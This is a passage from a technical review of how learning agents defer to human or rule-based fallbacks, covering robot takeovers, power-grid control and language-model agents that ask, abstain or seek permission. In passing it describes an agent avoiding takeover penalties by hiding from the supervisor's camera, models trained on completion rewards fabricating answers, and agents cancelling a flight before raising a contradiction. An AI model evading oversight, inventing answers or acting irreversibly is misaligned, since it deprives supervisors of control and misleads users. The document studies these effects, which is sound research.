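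Designers can set the penalty to match the actual burden of using the fallback, such as the time it takes from a person. This leads to the right decision once the agent is trained, as in the rule for asking a human expert, but the penalty may be too low to make an untrained agent practise. Designers can instead start with a high penalty and lower it, but this risks pushing the agent to act alone when it is least competent. That risk is acceptable in a simulator, or when an outside trigger can still overrule the agent.

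Another option is to delete the episodes in which the fallback acted, so that the agent gets neither credit nor blame. Orseau and Armstrong warn that this is likely to introduce its own bias. If a person stops a robot every time it is about to fall into a ditch, and those episodes are deleted, the only remaining episodes of driving near the edge are the ones that went well.

SAILR, the advantage-based method described earlier, penalises interventions so that the agent learns to work without its fallback. If the fallback will stay in place, the agent should instead add up the reward from every step the fallback controls, and then compare deferring with acting.

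*Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026) uses a much smaller penalty for human takeovers. The penalty is 0.05 for the last action before a takeover, 0.03 for the one before it, and 0.018 for the one before that. Only the first two takeovers in an episode are penalised, so the total penalty can't exceed about 0.2. The reward is 10 for success and −2 for failure, so an agent that succeeds after several takeovers still scores far higher than one that fails without any.

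An agent can reduce any penalty for takeovers either by making fewer mistakes or by making the person less likely to step in, for instance by driving where the camera can't see it. Off-Switch is a simple version of the second.

It may be cleanest to set the penalty for using the fallback to match its actual downside and have a separate rule provide the practice, so that the penalty doesn't also have to make the agent practise. If that rule makes the agent act on a random 10% of steps in the clear lane, practice reduces reward by 0.03 per step at first, and the agent completes its 1,000 practice steps in about 10,000 steps. This proposal combines the arguments above and has not been tested directly.

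### Takeovers as new demonstrations

When a person takes over, the log also contains what that person did next. These actions are demonstrations from states that the clone reached by itself. DAgger collects such data too, but Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues (2019) point out in *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* that it leaves the clone in control, so the clone can cause an accident.

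In one method, a person supervises a clone as it lands a simulated drone on a small platform. Whenever the clone goes wrong, the person holds down a joystick trigger, flies the drone back on course and lets go. The program adds those actions to the demonstrations and immediately trains the clone on them. The resulting policies landed the drone more successfully than policies trained on the same amount of human data from demonstrations alone, and needed 32% less data on average to reach that performance.

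This is still cloning, as is HG-DAgger, an earlier method in which the person also decides when to take over. RLIF added reinforcement learning by treating the takeover itself as a negative reward, which lets the agent learn even when the person's corrections are poor. HIL-SERL combines initial demonstrations, takeovers and a reward for success to train a whole policy on a real robot. Newer systems freeze the clone and learn only a residual action.

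Res-HIL is one of them. The correction network starts by outputting zero, so the robot initially behaves exactly like the clone. The person can override the robot completely at any time. For each human action, the network learns to output

a_human − a_clone

while a critic pushes it towards actions with higher estimated returns. Half of each training batch comes from demonstrations and takeovers. A small penalty discourages large corrections but sets no hard cap on them.

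Iavorskaia and colleagues tested Res-HIL on a real robot arm. They trained it for 20 minutes on the easy peg task and 45 minutes on each of the others. Each success rate comes from 50 starting positions, averaged over three training runs. HIL-SERL and Res-HIL both started from 20 demonstrations.

| Task | Clone, 20 demonstrations | Clone, 100 demonstrations | HIL-SERL, final | Res-HIL, 10 minutes | Res-HIL, final |
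|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a peg, easy | 36% | 84% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Insert a peg, hard | 28% | 60% | 94% | 64% | 96% |
| Fit a vent lid | 44% | 80% | 84% | 50% | 100% |
| Route and plug in a cable, two cameras | 46% | 80% | 0% | 66% | 88% |
| Route and plug in a cable, three cameras | 70% | 92% | 0% | 92% | 100% |

HIL-SERL's failures on the vent task came from pushing the lid straight through the opening, which could damage the parts, instead of inserting one edge first. Res-HIL followed the demonstrated order. ResFiT, which learns corrections without takeovers, succeeded at most 4% of the time, even with 100 demonstrations. It did much better in its developers' tests on other tasks, so this comparison may understate how well it works.

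Human time is harder to compare. Iavorskaia and colleagues report the share of steps under human control, which fell to nearly zero on the easy peg task and was generally lower than HIL-SERL's, but this share leaves out the time someone spends watching the robot act alone. Recording 100 demonstrations took about 30 minutes for the peg, 45 for the vent and 60 for the cable. At that pace, 20 demonstrations of the hard peg task take 6 minutes. Including them, the full Res-HIL training needs about 51 minutes of someone's attention, compared with 30 for recording 100 demonstrations, but it raises success from 60% to 96%. On the cable task with three cameras, Res-HIL needed about 22 minutes of attention to match the 92% success of the clone trained on 100 demonstrations, which took 60 minutes to record.

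In the ablations, all on the easy peg task, cloning the human actions was the most important use of the takeovers. Without it, Res-HIL reached only 20% success in 30 minutes, even though the critic still learned from those actions. Without the penalty before takeovers, Res-HIL reached 92% but kept needing help. Starting the corrections from random values instead of zero doubled the training time from 8 to 16 minutes but didn't lower the final success rate.

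The modified-action framework may explain the penalty's effect. Res-HIL trains its critic to evaluate the executed action as if the agent will choose the next one, even when a person does. This is the same pattern as in virtual Sarsa, which ignores overrides. If this reading is right, the agent has little reason to avoid takeovers until the designers add a penalty for them to the reward. Iavorskaia and colleagues don't make this connection.

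In *HiL-ResRL*, Liu, Mai and colleagues (2026) let the person add a correction to the clone's action instead of replacing it. They tested two types of clone on three tasks: picking and placing an aviation plug, standing it upright, and inserting it into a socket with several holes. The clones had learned from 50 demonstrations of each of the first two tasks and 80 of the third, and succeeded 50% to 80% of the time. After 40 to 90 minutes of training with human corrections, success rose above 90%.

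In an hour of training on the socket task, the robot made 2 emergency stops with a person helping and 15 without. The person made training safer, but the trained agent may not be safer alone. The person also judged success and reset the robot when it got stuck, and Liu and colleagues don't report how much time the person spent on any of this.

### What takeover data leave out

Takeovers provide data only from states where a supervisor decided to step in, so mistakes the supervisor doesn't notice never appear as corrections. In Res-HIL's experiments, the operator took over when failure or damage seemed likely and let go once the robot could recover. If the delivery robot's supervisor followed the same rule, the takeovers would show a lot of steering away from the ditch but very little ordinary driving. An agent that learned from them alone might forget how to drive along the lane, so the original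 demonstrations have to stay in the training data.

The log also doesn't show what the agent's own action would have done. Suppose the robot heads towards the ditch 100 times and would have turned back by itself 60 times, but a cautious supervisor takes over every time. The data then contain 100 corrections and no recoveries, and a penalty for takeovers treats all 100 approaches as mistakes. The agent may become too cautious to use the right side of the lane, and the log wouldn't show that this caution was unnecessary.

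Slow reactions can also cause the wrong actions to be penalised. Res-HIL's robot acts seven times per second, and its penalty covers less than half a second before each takeover. If the operator needs a full second to react, the action that prompted the takeover gets no direct penalty, and later actions are penalised instead. The critic can pass some of the penalty back to earlier actions, but it needs more experience to learn this.

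Where mistakes do little harm, the designer can fill in some of the missing outcomes by skipping one in ten takeovers at random and recording what happens. Skipping some takeovers resembles the condition in Orseau and Armstrong's proof that θ stays below 1. This would be reasonable on the grass verge, where a mistake delays the robot by one step. On the ditch side, the missing outcomes have to come from a simulator, and they are only as reliable as its model of the edge.

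## A worked case in power-grid control

In research on controlling electricity grids, one line of agents combines a clone of a rule-based controller, reinforcement learning, tight limits on when and how the agent may act, and a default of doing nothing. A later competition on the same simulated grid let agents alert a human operator.

### The task

A transmission line that carries too much power overheats and sags, and may have to disconnect. Its power then flows along other lines and can overload those too, until a region loses its supply. Operators can't choose which lines the power takes, because physics determines how it divides among them. They can pay power stations to produce more or less, or they can change how the lines connect, which costs almost nothing.

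Lines meet at substations, where each one connects to a metal bar called a busbar. A substation with two busbars can act as one junction or as two separate ones. Suppose lines A and B bring 90 and 50 megawatts into a substation, and lines C and D, with limits of 80 and 120 megawatts, carry the power away. With everything on one busbar, 90 megawatts happen to leave through C, which puts it at 113% of its limit. If an operator connects A to D on one busbar and B to C on the other, C carries 50 megawatts and D carries 90, so neither is above 75%. (In a real grid, the incoming flows would change as well.)

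Since 2019, the French grid operator RTE has run competitions in this task under the name Learning to Run a Power Network. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) describes the rules. Each simulation step represents five minutes. A line disconnects if it stays above its limit for three steps in a row, and the episode ends in failure as soon as any consumer or power station is cut off. The agent can reconfigure only one substation per step. One of the 2020 competitions used about a third of a standard 118-substation test grid and added an opponent that disconnected lines without warning.

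### Four stages of training

Lehna, Viebahn and colleagues (2023), in *Managing power grids through topology actions*, studied and extended the method of Binbinchen, the team that came second in that competition. The method has four stages:

1. The Teacher waits until some line exceeds 92.5% of its capacity. It then simulates all 66,918 possible substation changes and carries out the one that leaves the busiest line with the lowest load. Binbinchen kept the 208 changes that the Teacher used most often.
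2. The Tutor is a complete rule-based controller. When the busiest line exceeds 90%, it simulates the 208 changes, carries out the best one, and records the state and the action.
3. The Junior is a neural network that clones the Tutor from those records.
4. The Senior is the same network, warm-started from the Junior's weights. It trains with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that discourages large changes in any one update.

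The first stage is an action mask that removes 99.7% of the possible changes. More than 97.9% of the possible changes concerned a single substation with many connections, so without the mask the network would mostly be choosing among changes to that substation. But the Teacher looks only one step ahead, so a change that helps only in combination with a later one would seldom get onto the list of allowed changes, and reinforcement learning cannot add it back.

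The Junior picks the same action as the Tutor about 37% of the time. At that error rate, the quadratic bound on a clone's loss guarantees nothing, even over two decisions. But the Tutor's action is among the Junior's first 20 choices 92% of the time, compared with about 10% for a random ranking. In use, a program simulates the Junior's choices in order until it finds a suitable one, so a good ranking matters more than a correct first choice. If the Tutor's action is tenth on the list, the program reaches it within ten simulations instead of 208.

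The demonstrator here, the Tutor, is a program, so DAgger would not take up anyone's time. Van der Sar and colleagues suggest methods like DAgger, but the Junior learned only from the Tutor's own runs.

### Above and below 90%

While every line is below 90% of its capacity, the neural network has no authority, and the program only reconnects disconnected lines when the rules allow. When any line exceeds 90%, the network must choose one of 208 actions, which don't include doing nothing. A fixed rule therefore decides whether to act, and the clone learns only which action to take, so it can't learn to do nothing from logs in which doing nothing is common.

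During PPO training, the Senior receives the sum of the rewards from the inactive steps. If each step earned 1, a switch that kept the load down for 200 steps would earn 200, and one that kept it down for two steps would earn 2. Crediting the agent with the default action's reward can't teach it to defer here, because it can collect that reward only by bringing the load down.

*HUGO* (Lehna, Holzhüter and colleagues, 2024) describes a later version of the agent for the full 118-substation grid, which also defaults to doing nothing when it finds no suitable action. Lehna and colleagues expect the grid to fail soon in such cases. Doing nothing is reasonable on a calm grid, but when a line is above its limit, it only lets the 15 minutes run out. An agent that never acted survived a median of 229 steps on this grid, or about 19 hours of a simulated week.

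### Rules against learning

Lehna and colleagues added two rules from ordinary grid practice to the 2020 method. The first prepares for the loss of a line. For each candidate action a, the program simulates the loss of each line l in a chosen set, and picks the action whose worst case is mildest:

a* = argminₐ maxₗ ρ(a, l)

where ρ(a, l) is the predicted load on the busiest line as a share of its capacity. A Teacher that used this criterion contributed another 300 actions, for a total of 508. The second rule returns substations to their normal layout when every line is below 80%, provided that a simulation shows no harm.

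Each agent ran on 24 test scenarios with 30 random seeds. A score of 0 equals the result of taking no action, 80 means completing every scenario, and 100 also requires the lowest running costs.

| Agent | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Earlier expert system | 26.5 | 4.5 |
| Original Tutor | 38.4 | 4.2 |
| Tutor, prepared for line loss | 41.9 | 4.1 |
| Tutor with both rules | 48.9 | 4.7 |
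| Senior with both rules | 49.1 | 4.1 |

The two rules added 10.5 points to the Tutor's score. Replacing the Tutor's search with the trained network added 0.2, but given the variation between seeds, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from −2.0 to +2.5. The Senior's advantage was speed. If the Tutor checks the loss of ten lines for each of 300 actions, it needs 3,000 simulations for one decision, whereas the Senior's ranking usually leads to a suitable action sooner. On a larger grid with more actions, the Tutor could be too slow to use.

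The original Senior from 2020 isn't in the table because it performed poorly on all 30 seeds with a newer version of the simulator. Lehna and colleagues don't explain why. The original Tutor still worked with that version.

### Less authority, better results

Tightening the limit on when the agent may act often improved its performance on the grid, although authority limits usually reduce performance to some extent. Van der Sar and colleagues trained PPO agents on a small grid with 14 substations and varied the load at which the agent takes over, both in training and in use. The table shows the share of episodes completed when no opponent was present.

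| Threshold in training | 80% in use | 90% in use | 95% in use | 99% in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 13.0% | 56.8% | 64.6% | 60.6% |
| 90% | 10.8% | 46.6% | 74.6% | 75.6% |
| 95% | 1.8% | 42.4% | 78.6% | 91.6% |
| 99% | 2.4% | 32.0% | 73.8% | 92.6% |

Every agent did worst when it could act from 80% line loading, including the one trained with that threshold. Van der Sar and colleagues argue that interfering with a safe grid tends to make it less stable. When an opponent disconnected lines, no agent completed an episode, but agents still survived longest with a threshold of 99% in use. The researchers expect a threshold above 100% to do harm, because lines could disconnect before the agent acted.

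The result also holds on the larger grid. In *HUGO*, a Senior that acted from 95% scored 37.1, while one retrained to act from 85% scored 33.1 and took more computing time. But the best threshold depends on the default. Waiting until 99% works if the grid usually recovers by itself and one switch can still rescue it, which would be a poor assumption for a robot heading towards a ditch.

### Copying more than the best action

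One reason for the Junior's low accuracy may be that several actions are often almost equally good. The Tutor calculates the effect of each one, but ordinary cloning keeps only the winner and treats every other choice as equally wrong. Hassouna, Holzhüter and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control*, keep the rest of the information. For each state, they give every action a a share of the label:

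label(a) = exp(−ρₐ / τ) / Σ exp(−ρ / τ)

Here ρₐ is the predicted load on the busiest line after action a, the sum runs over all actions, and τ is 0.01. Suppose three actions would leave the busiest line at 85%, 86% and 95%. An ordinary label gives the first action a probability of 100%. The soft label gives the three actions 73%, 27% and 0.003%, so training penalises the network much less for favouring the second action than for favouring the third. Training minimises the KL divergence between these labels and the network's own probabilities.

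Soft labels therefore give cloning a measure of how bad each mistake is. They also have, by construction, the exponential form that Dodeja and colleagues had to assume for their demonstrators, although they measure only the load one step ahead, not long-term value. (The connection between the two methods is an inference from their formulas.)

Hassouna and colleagues tested clones on the 118-substation grid with 2,030 actions, 52 scenarios and 20 seeds. Some clones used an ordinary neural network, and others used a graph neural network, which processes the grid as a set of connected components. The rule-based expert that the clones copied scored 37.9.

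| Labels | Ordinary network | Graph network |
|---|---|---|
| Best action only | 37.5 | 38.3 |
| Soft labels | 40.7 | 43.8 |

The clones trained with ordinary labels did about as well as the expert they copied, and those trained with soft labels did better. Hassouna and colleagues suggest that soft labels lead the network to prefer actions that work in many states, whereas the expert takes whichever action looks best for the next five minutes. Using a graph network made little difference without soft labels. Checking the ten highest-ranked actions against the loss of a power line raised the best score to 44.4, 17% above the expert's.

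None of these clones was trained with reinforcement learning, yet the best of them beat the warm-started Senior. The Senior scored 37.1 as published and 39.4 after Hassouna and colleagues fixed a software problem. The simulator had been rejecting any substation change that also set the position of a disconnected line, so a single failed line could block every action at the substations at both its ends. In effect, the problem unintentionally limited the agent's authority when it most needed to act.

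The soft-label agent's fallback rule also has a weakness. The agent executes the first action on its list that should bring every line below 90%, or does nothing if no action would. Taken literally, if the busiest line is at 120% and the best action would bring it down to 95%, the agent does nothing and lets the line disconnect. The version that checks for line losses picks the best of its ten candidates instead.

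Hassouna and colleagues intend their system to recommend actions and leave the final decision to human operators. In the tests, the simulator carried out the agent's choices directly.

### Alerting an operator

*Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition in which agents could raise an alarm when they expected to fail. The competition used the smaller grid from 2020, divided into three regions, and an alarm had to name the region where the trouble would start.

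To discourage constant alarms, the organisers gave each agent an attention budget. Each alarm used 1 unit, and the budget recovered by 1.5 units a day while the agent sent no alarms, up to a maximum of 3. An agent with a full budget could send three alarms in quick succession, but then had to wait 16 hours before sending another.

The organisers assumed that an operator would ideally have 35 minutes' warning, enough to study the problem and make an informed decision. An alarm counted if it came more than 10 minutes and less than an hour before the blackout. The published results fit the formula

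alarm score = 100 · [1 − ((m − 35) / 25)²] · F

where m is the warning time in minutes, and F is 1 for the right region and two thirds for a wrong one. An alarm 20 minutes before a blackout scored 64 if it named the right region and 43 if it didn't. A blackout without a valid alarm scored −200, and a scenario without a blackout scored 100. The alarm score made up 30% of the total and the cost of operating the grid 70%. Over 24 scenarios, a perfect alarm before an otherwise unannounced blackout was worth 3.75 points of the final score.

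The two best agents each got through 16 of the 24 scenarios without a blackout. The winner gave a valid alarm before five of its eight blackouts, and the runner-up before four. The winner's other three alarms came 10 minutes before the blackout, slightly too late to be valid, typically after the opponent had disconnected a major line. Judging by the scores, only one of the nine valid alarms named the right region, while random guessing would have got about three right.

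The winner searched for sequences of up to four actions and raised an alarm only if none relieved the overload. It sent 0.63 alarms a day, or roughly 80 over the whole test, and correctly announced five blackouts. The other alarms weren't necessarily mistakes, since the agent may have escaped real danger. The runner-up reacted to overloads more readily and spent 10% of the time without enough budget for an alarm, compared with 1.5% for the winner.

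Marot and colleagues also paired simple alarm rules with two agents, one that did nothing and one that used expert rules and simulation. Both agents failed in all 24 scenarios.

| Alarm rule | Valid alarms, do-nothing agent | Valid alarms, expert agent |
|---|---|---|
| A line is out and another is overloaded | 14 of 24 | 10 of 24 |
| The same, plus simulated loss of further lines | 21 of 24 | 13 of 24 |

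The more capable agent was harder to predict. It resolved many overloads by itself, so the rules wasted its budget on problems it could handle, and its remaining failures had less obvious causes. A trigger designed around a weak clone may therefore become less accurate as reinforcement learning improves the agent. This is an inference, because neither agent changed during the test.

No operator acted on the alarms, which had no effect on the simulated grid, and the agent carried on until the blackout. The competition measured how well agents predict their own failures, which a handover requires. It did not test whether a person with 35 minutes' warning could have prevented the blackout, or account for any decline in the operator's readiness between alarms.

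### Comparisons still missing

Van der Sar and colleagues survey 22 solutions to the grid task. Eight use imitation, five of them as a warm start, and all 22 also rely on hand-written rules. Lehna and colleagues didn't compare a Senior that started from the Junior's weights with one that started from random weights, and the survey's own experiments cover thresholds, rewards, action lists and several rules, but not cloning. The warm start is popular here mainly because of competition results for whole systems.

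It is also unclear what PPO adds to the clone, because Lehna and colleagues didn't test the Junior as an agent. The nearest comparison is on the larger grid, where an ordinary clone scored 37.5 and the corrected Senior scored 39.4. The two also differ in their networks and in the load at which they act, and the gap is small enough to be due to chance. Hassouna and colleagues leave reinforcement learning starting from a soft-label clone to future work.

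A fair test would run four agents with the same 508 actions, 90% threshold and simulation check: the clone alone, PPO from the clone, PPO from random weights, and an untrained network. The untrained network would propose actions in an arbitrary order, but the simulation check would still reject the bad ones, so its score would measure how much the check achieves without any learning. Given the variation Lehna and colleagues found, each agent would need about 300 seeds, ten times as many as they used, for an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference between two of them.

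## Language-model agents with limited permissions

A language-model agent reads text, such as a user's request or a program's output, and writes messages to the user and commands for software to carry out, such as editing a file or sending an email. These agents have a counterpart to each part discussed so far, but several correspond only loosely.

| Part | In a language-model agent | Where the match is loose |
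|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Pre-training on large amounts of text, then supervised fine-tuning on worked examples | Most of the text shows what people wrote, not what they knew or did |
| Reinforcement learning | Rewards for finished tasks, such as code that passes its tests | Code can pass its tests even if the agent did something the user didn't want |
| Authority limit | Permissions for tools, files and networks | Many limits are only written instructions |
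| Fallback | Asking the user, stopping or declining | The agent often has to choose it |

Pre-training maximises the same sum of log-probabilities as behaviour cloning, with the preceding text as the state and the next token as the action. But writers know things they don't write down, so a model can learn to write as if it had information that it lacks.

Supervised fine-tuning is closer to strict behaviour cloning, because each example pairs a request with a good response, which may include tool use. Like the delivery robot's demonstrators, the people who write the examples seldom need a fallback, so the data will probably contain few responses that ask a question unless developers add them.

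### Permissions and instructions

A permission that software enforces works like an action mask. If the agent has no password for a database, it can't delete the records, however it was trained. The instruction "don't delete any records" only changes the text the agent reads, so whether the agent obeys depends on its training, and further training can make it less obedient. But instructions can express limits that are hard to program, such as "ask me before you promise a customer anything".

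Enforced permissions can also be looser than they look. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, lets users write rules that allow some commands without a permission prompt. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written such a rule by June 2026. Many of these rules allow any command that starts the Python interpreter, and a Python program can do almost anything the user can.

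A permission prompt combines an enforced trigger with a human decision. The software holds back a command until the user approves it, so the agent can't skip this step. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes these prompts as the default for running commands and changing files. Users can avoid repeated approvals by confining the agent to a sandbox, an isolated environment that takes work to configure, or by switching off the prompts.

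### What imitation teaches about asking

An agent has to learn when to ask if no software forces it to. In *When to Ask, When to Answer*, Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026) trained a small language model to identify which item in a shop a customer means. The model is given a list of candidates and can ask up to three questions, about the brand or price for example, before naming one. A right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −1, and each question subtracts 0.1. With two candidates left, guessing scores 0 on average, while asking a question that separates them and then answering scores 0.9. By the value-of-asking rule, if one question would identify the item, the model should skip it only when its best guess has more than a 95% chance of being right.

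In the supervised stage, the model copies an oracle, a program that asks the question that best divides the remaining candidates and answers when only one is left. Since the cloning loss contains no reward, it gives a needless question the same weight as a wrong answer and doesn't account for the penalty for asking. If that penalty rose to 1.5, guessing between two candidates would be better than asking, but the cloned model would still ask.

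The original data contained few examples of repeated questions. Of 11,082 training conversations, 7,405 needed no question and only 162 needed exactly three. Khebour and Krishnaswamy added 18,600 synthetic conversations for the supervised stage, so that conversations needing one, two or three questions were each as common as those needing none. *Abstain-R1* (2026) similarly balances its supervised data, with about equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. The example responses to unanswerable questions first decline to guess, then ask for the missing information or state what is missing.

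Khebour and Krishnaswamy then freeze the supervised model. In their method, BACE, the frozen model writes one possible question and one possible answer at each turn, and reinforcement learning trains only a separate chooser that estimates which is worth more. Learning when to ask therefore can't damage the wording of the questions. BACE asked the right number of questions more consistently than two methods that retrained the model itself. *AgentAsk* (2025) similarly separates whether to ask from what to ask, but within the supervised stage. Its labels include "no question needed", and the loss for a question's wording applies only where there is a question.

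Worked examples can also help without training. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), a study of language models that control robots, two models abstained at rates of 18.2% and 15.4% by default. With a few examples in the prompt, including one abstention for each category of problem, the rates rose to 90.5% and 76.0%. These rates alone don't show whether the models also began to refuse reasonable requests.

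### When only completion counts

Reinforcement learning can teach an agent how valuable it is to ask a question, but only if the reward reflects that value. If a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and anything else gets 0, guessing is always at least as good as declining to answer, so training gradually makes declining less likely.

*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) found this effect with unanswerable mathematics problems. Standard reinforcement learning could reduce models' refusal rate by more than 80%, and the models confidently made up answers instead. Making 10% of the training problems unanswerable restored much of the appropriate refusal, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems. This is fairly direct evidence that rewarding completion alone can weaken a fallback.

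A 10% share of unanswerable problems can work only if the model learns to recognise some of them. Suppose a correct refusal and a correct answer each earn 1, and any other response earns 0. A model that couldn't tell the problems apart would average 0.1 by always declining, but it would earn more by always answering if it could solve over 11% of the solvable problems.

Agents that use tools can cause harm beyond giving a wrong answer. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should carry out one task in each pair. The other contains a single change that makes it wrong to proceed, such as a missing detail or two conflicting records, and the agent should decline or ask. On average, the models handled 80.6% of the tasks they should carry out correctly, and 59.1% of those where they should decline or ask. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro,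 handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs. An agent that chose at random whether to proceed could expect to do so in at most 25%.

The models were hardly more cautious when an action would change something. When they should have abstained, they refused 63% of the time if the task involved such an action and 62% of the time if it only involved supplying information. On one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. When the warning sign appeared only during the task, the agent had already received it in a tool's output in 74% of the failures, so better detection alone would not have been enough.

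Models can become more capable without getting worse at abstaining. Newer Claude and Gemini models abstained correctly more often than their predecessors, by 13 and 22 percentage points respectively. Newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at completing tasks but worse at abstaining. The models differ in far more than their rewards, so this comparison can't show whether rewarding completion caused the decline.

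### Rewarding good questions

Agents could gain a lot by asking users for clarification. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) gave programming agents incomplete instructions and found that interaction with a user improved their performance by up to 74%. But the agents had trouble telling complete instructions from incomplete ones.

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) measured both missed and needless questions. They took programming and database tasks and introduced three to five gaps into each, such as a missing value or two conflicting requirements. Many gaps become apparent only after the agent starts work. The agent can ask a simulated human, which supplies the missing information only if the question is specific enough. The table gives the database results, where a pass means at least one success in three attempts.

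| Model | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Gaps it never asked about | Needless questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 86.0% | 44.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 77.3% | 45.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 40.8% | 64.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 38.8% | 45.7% |

On the programming tasks, the same models passed 67% to 85% with full information and 1% to 9% when they had to ask for what was missing. The later GPT-5.5 did best across both kinds of task, but passed only 29%.

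Part of the drop comes from task selection, because Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that models almost never passed without asking. An agent also needs the answer to every question to pass a task. If it asks about each of four gaps independently with a probability of 61%, it asks about all four in 14% of attempts, and in at least one of three attempts 36% of the time. That is close to Claude Opus 4.6's pass rate, so even an agent that asks about most of the gaps can fail most of the tasks.

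Trinh and colleagues then trained a model with 32 billion parameters by reinforcement learning. The agent received 0.3 for each useful question and −0.1 for each useless one, plus the share of gaps it had found by the end. In a task with four gaps, finding one adds 0.3 + 0.25 to the reward, so asking a question raises the expected reward if it has more than about a 15% chance of being useful. A busy person might want the agent to ask only when that chance is much higher.

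On 30 held-out tasks of each kind, the trained model missed fewer gaps, asked a smaller proportion of useless questions and passed more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved performance on programming tasks, and vice versa. The reward did not include anything for finishing the task, so the higher pass rate presumably came from better questions. There was no supervised version for comparison.

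Li, Wu and Meng (2026) do make that comparison in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* Their models answer questions about financial tables, and some of the questions are ambiguous, for instance because they don't specify a year. The supervised stage uses example conversations with clarifying questions, and reinforcement learning follows. The answer score ranges from 0 to 1 and measures word overlap with the correct answer.

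| Model | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, prompted to choose | 32.9% | 41.0% | 0.481 |
| 7 billion, supervised only | 0% | 0% | 0.581 |
| 7 billion, then reinforcement learning | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |
| 3 billion, supervised only | 0% | 0% | 0.543 |
| 3 billion, then reinforcement learning | 53.9% | 17.9% | 0.673 |

The supervised models never asked questions, although their training conversations contained some. This may be the same effect as with logs that consist mostly of inaction, since only 16% of the queries in this dataset are ambiguous. *Reasoning While Asking* (2026) similarly describes supervised training as giving a model the ability to ask without optimising whether a question is necessary.

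Reinforcement learning can strengthen asking only if the model already asks occasionally after the supervised stage. Li and colleagues use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a policy-gradient method that compares each of several attempts at the same query, five in this case, with the group's average. If the model asks in none of the five, asking gets no credit. A model that asks in 1% of attempts would ask no questions in 95% of these groups.

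The reward has three parts. The answer score counts, and each question earns credit if the user's reply makes the correct answer more probable according to a frozen model. A bonus then depends on whether the query really was ambiguous. Asking earns 0.3 if it was and −0.3 if it wasn't, while not asking earns −0.3 if it was and 0 if it wasn't. If p is the agent's estimate of the probability that the query is ambiguous, the bonus alone favours asking when

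0.3p − 0.3(1 − p) > −0.3p

which simplifies to p > 1/3. That low threshold may partly explain the questions about clear queries. If 16% of the test queries are ambiguous, about 61% of the larger model's questions are needless, because clear queries are so much more common.

Without the bonus, the model asked about far fewer of the ambiguous queries, so rewarding good answers and informative replies wasn't enough. The bonus requires labels showing which queries are ambiguous, and ordinary work rarely has them.

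Other rewards are designed to reduce the number of questions. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) gives a needless question a lower reward than asking nothing, and *SpeakRL* (2025) reports higher task success with shorter conversations. But training can also leave an agent asking too few questions. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), training made models much better at serving simulated users. When the models could choose how many questions to ask patient users, though, they got fewer answers than when the number was fixed. On average, a model trained with patient users got 1.9 fewer answers, and one trained with impatient users got 4.8 fewer.

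### How people respond to requests

Real users, unlike simulated ones, get tired of questions. According to Anthropic's figures from August 2026, people approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but rejected 39% of the whole plans it presented. The high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless, because most of the prompts probably concerned safe commands.

Anthropic tested 1,053 paid participants, who knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through a programming session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of participants rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Participants were working in a test environment, so they may have been less careful than developers with their own code at stake.

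A separate program called auto mode, which Anthropic has since made the default on several plans, blocked 89.0% of the same commands. Humans caught only six that auto mode let through, so requiring both to approve would have raised that share to 89.6%. People who saw fewer prompts might pay more attention to each, but this test didn't measure that. Auto mode falls back to human approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

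According to Anthropic's own figures for a product it sells, among real sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Anthropic didn't assign users to the two modes at random, so some of the difference may come from the people and tasks involved.

Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permissions or told it not to ask again about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an earlier Anthropic study, in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. Cosmic, a software company's blog, puts the share at more than 40% for users with about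 750 sessions.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of around 9% compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions, according to notes on the study at jc-aiwiki. Experienced users seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in, much as a supervisor takes over from a robot, which works only while they are watching. The agent also asked for help. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic claims half of its AI agent tool calls are to do*, Claude asked about twice as many questions on highly complex tasks as on simple ones.

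Khebour and Krishnaswamy's reward subtracts 0.1 for every question, whether it is the first or the third. If real people review their fiftieth request less carefully than their fifth, each question also makes later answers less reliable. A designer could account for this by raising the penalty as questions accumulate, or by having the agent ask only before actions that are hard to undo. Both suggestions are inferences from the approval figures, and the training experiments above tested neither.

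### Staying within scope

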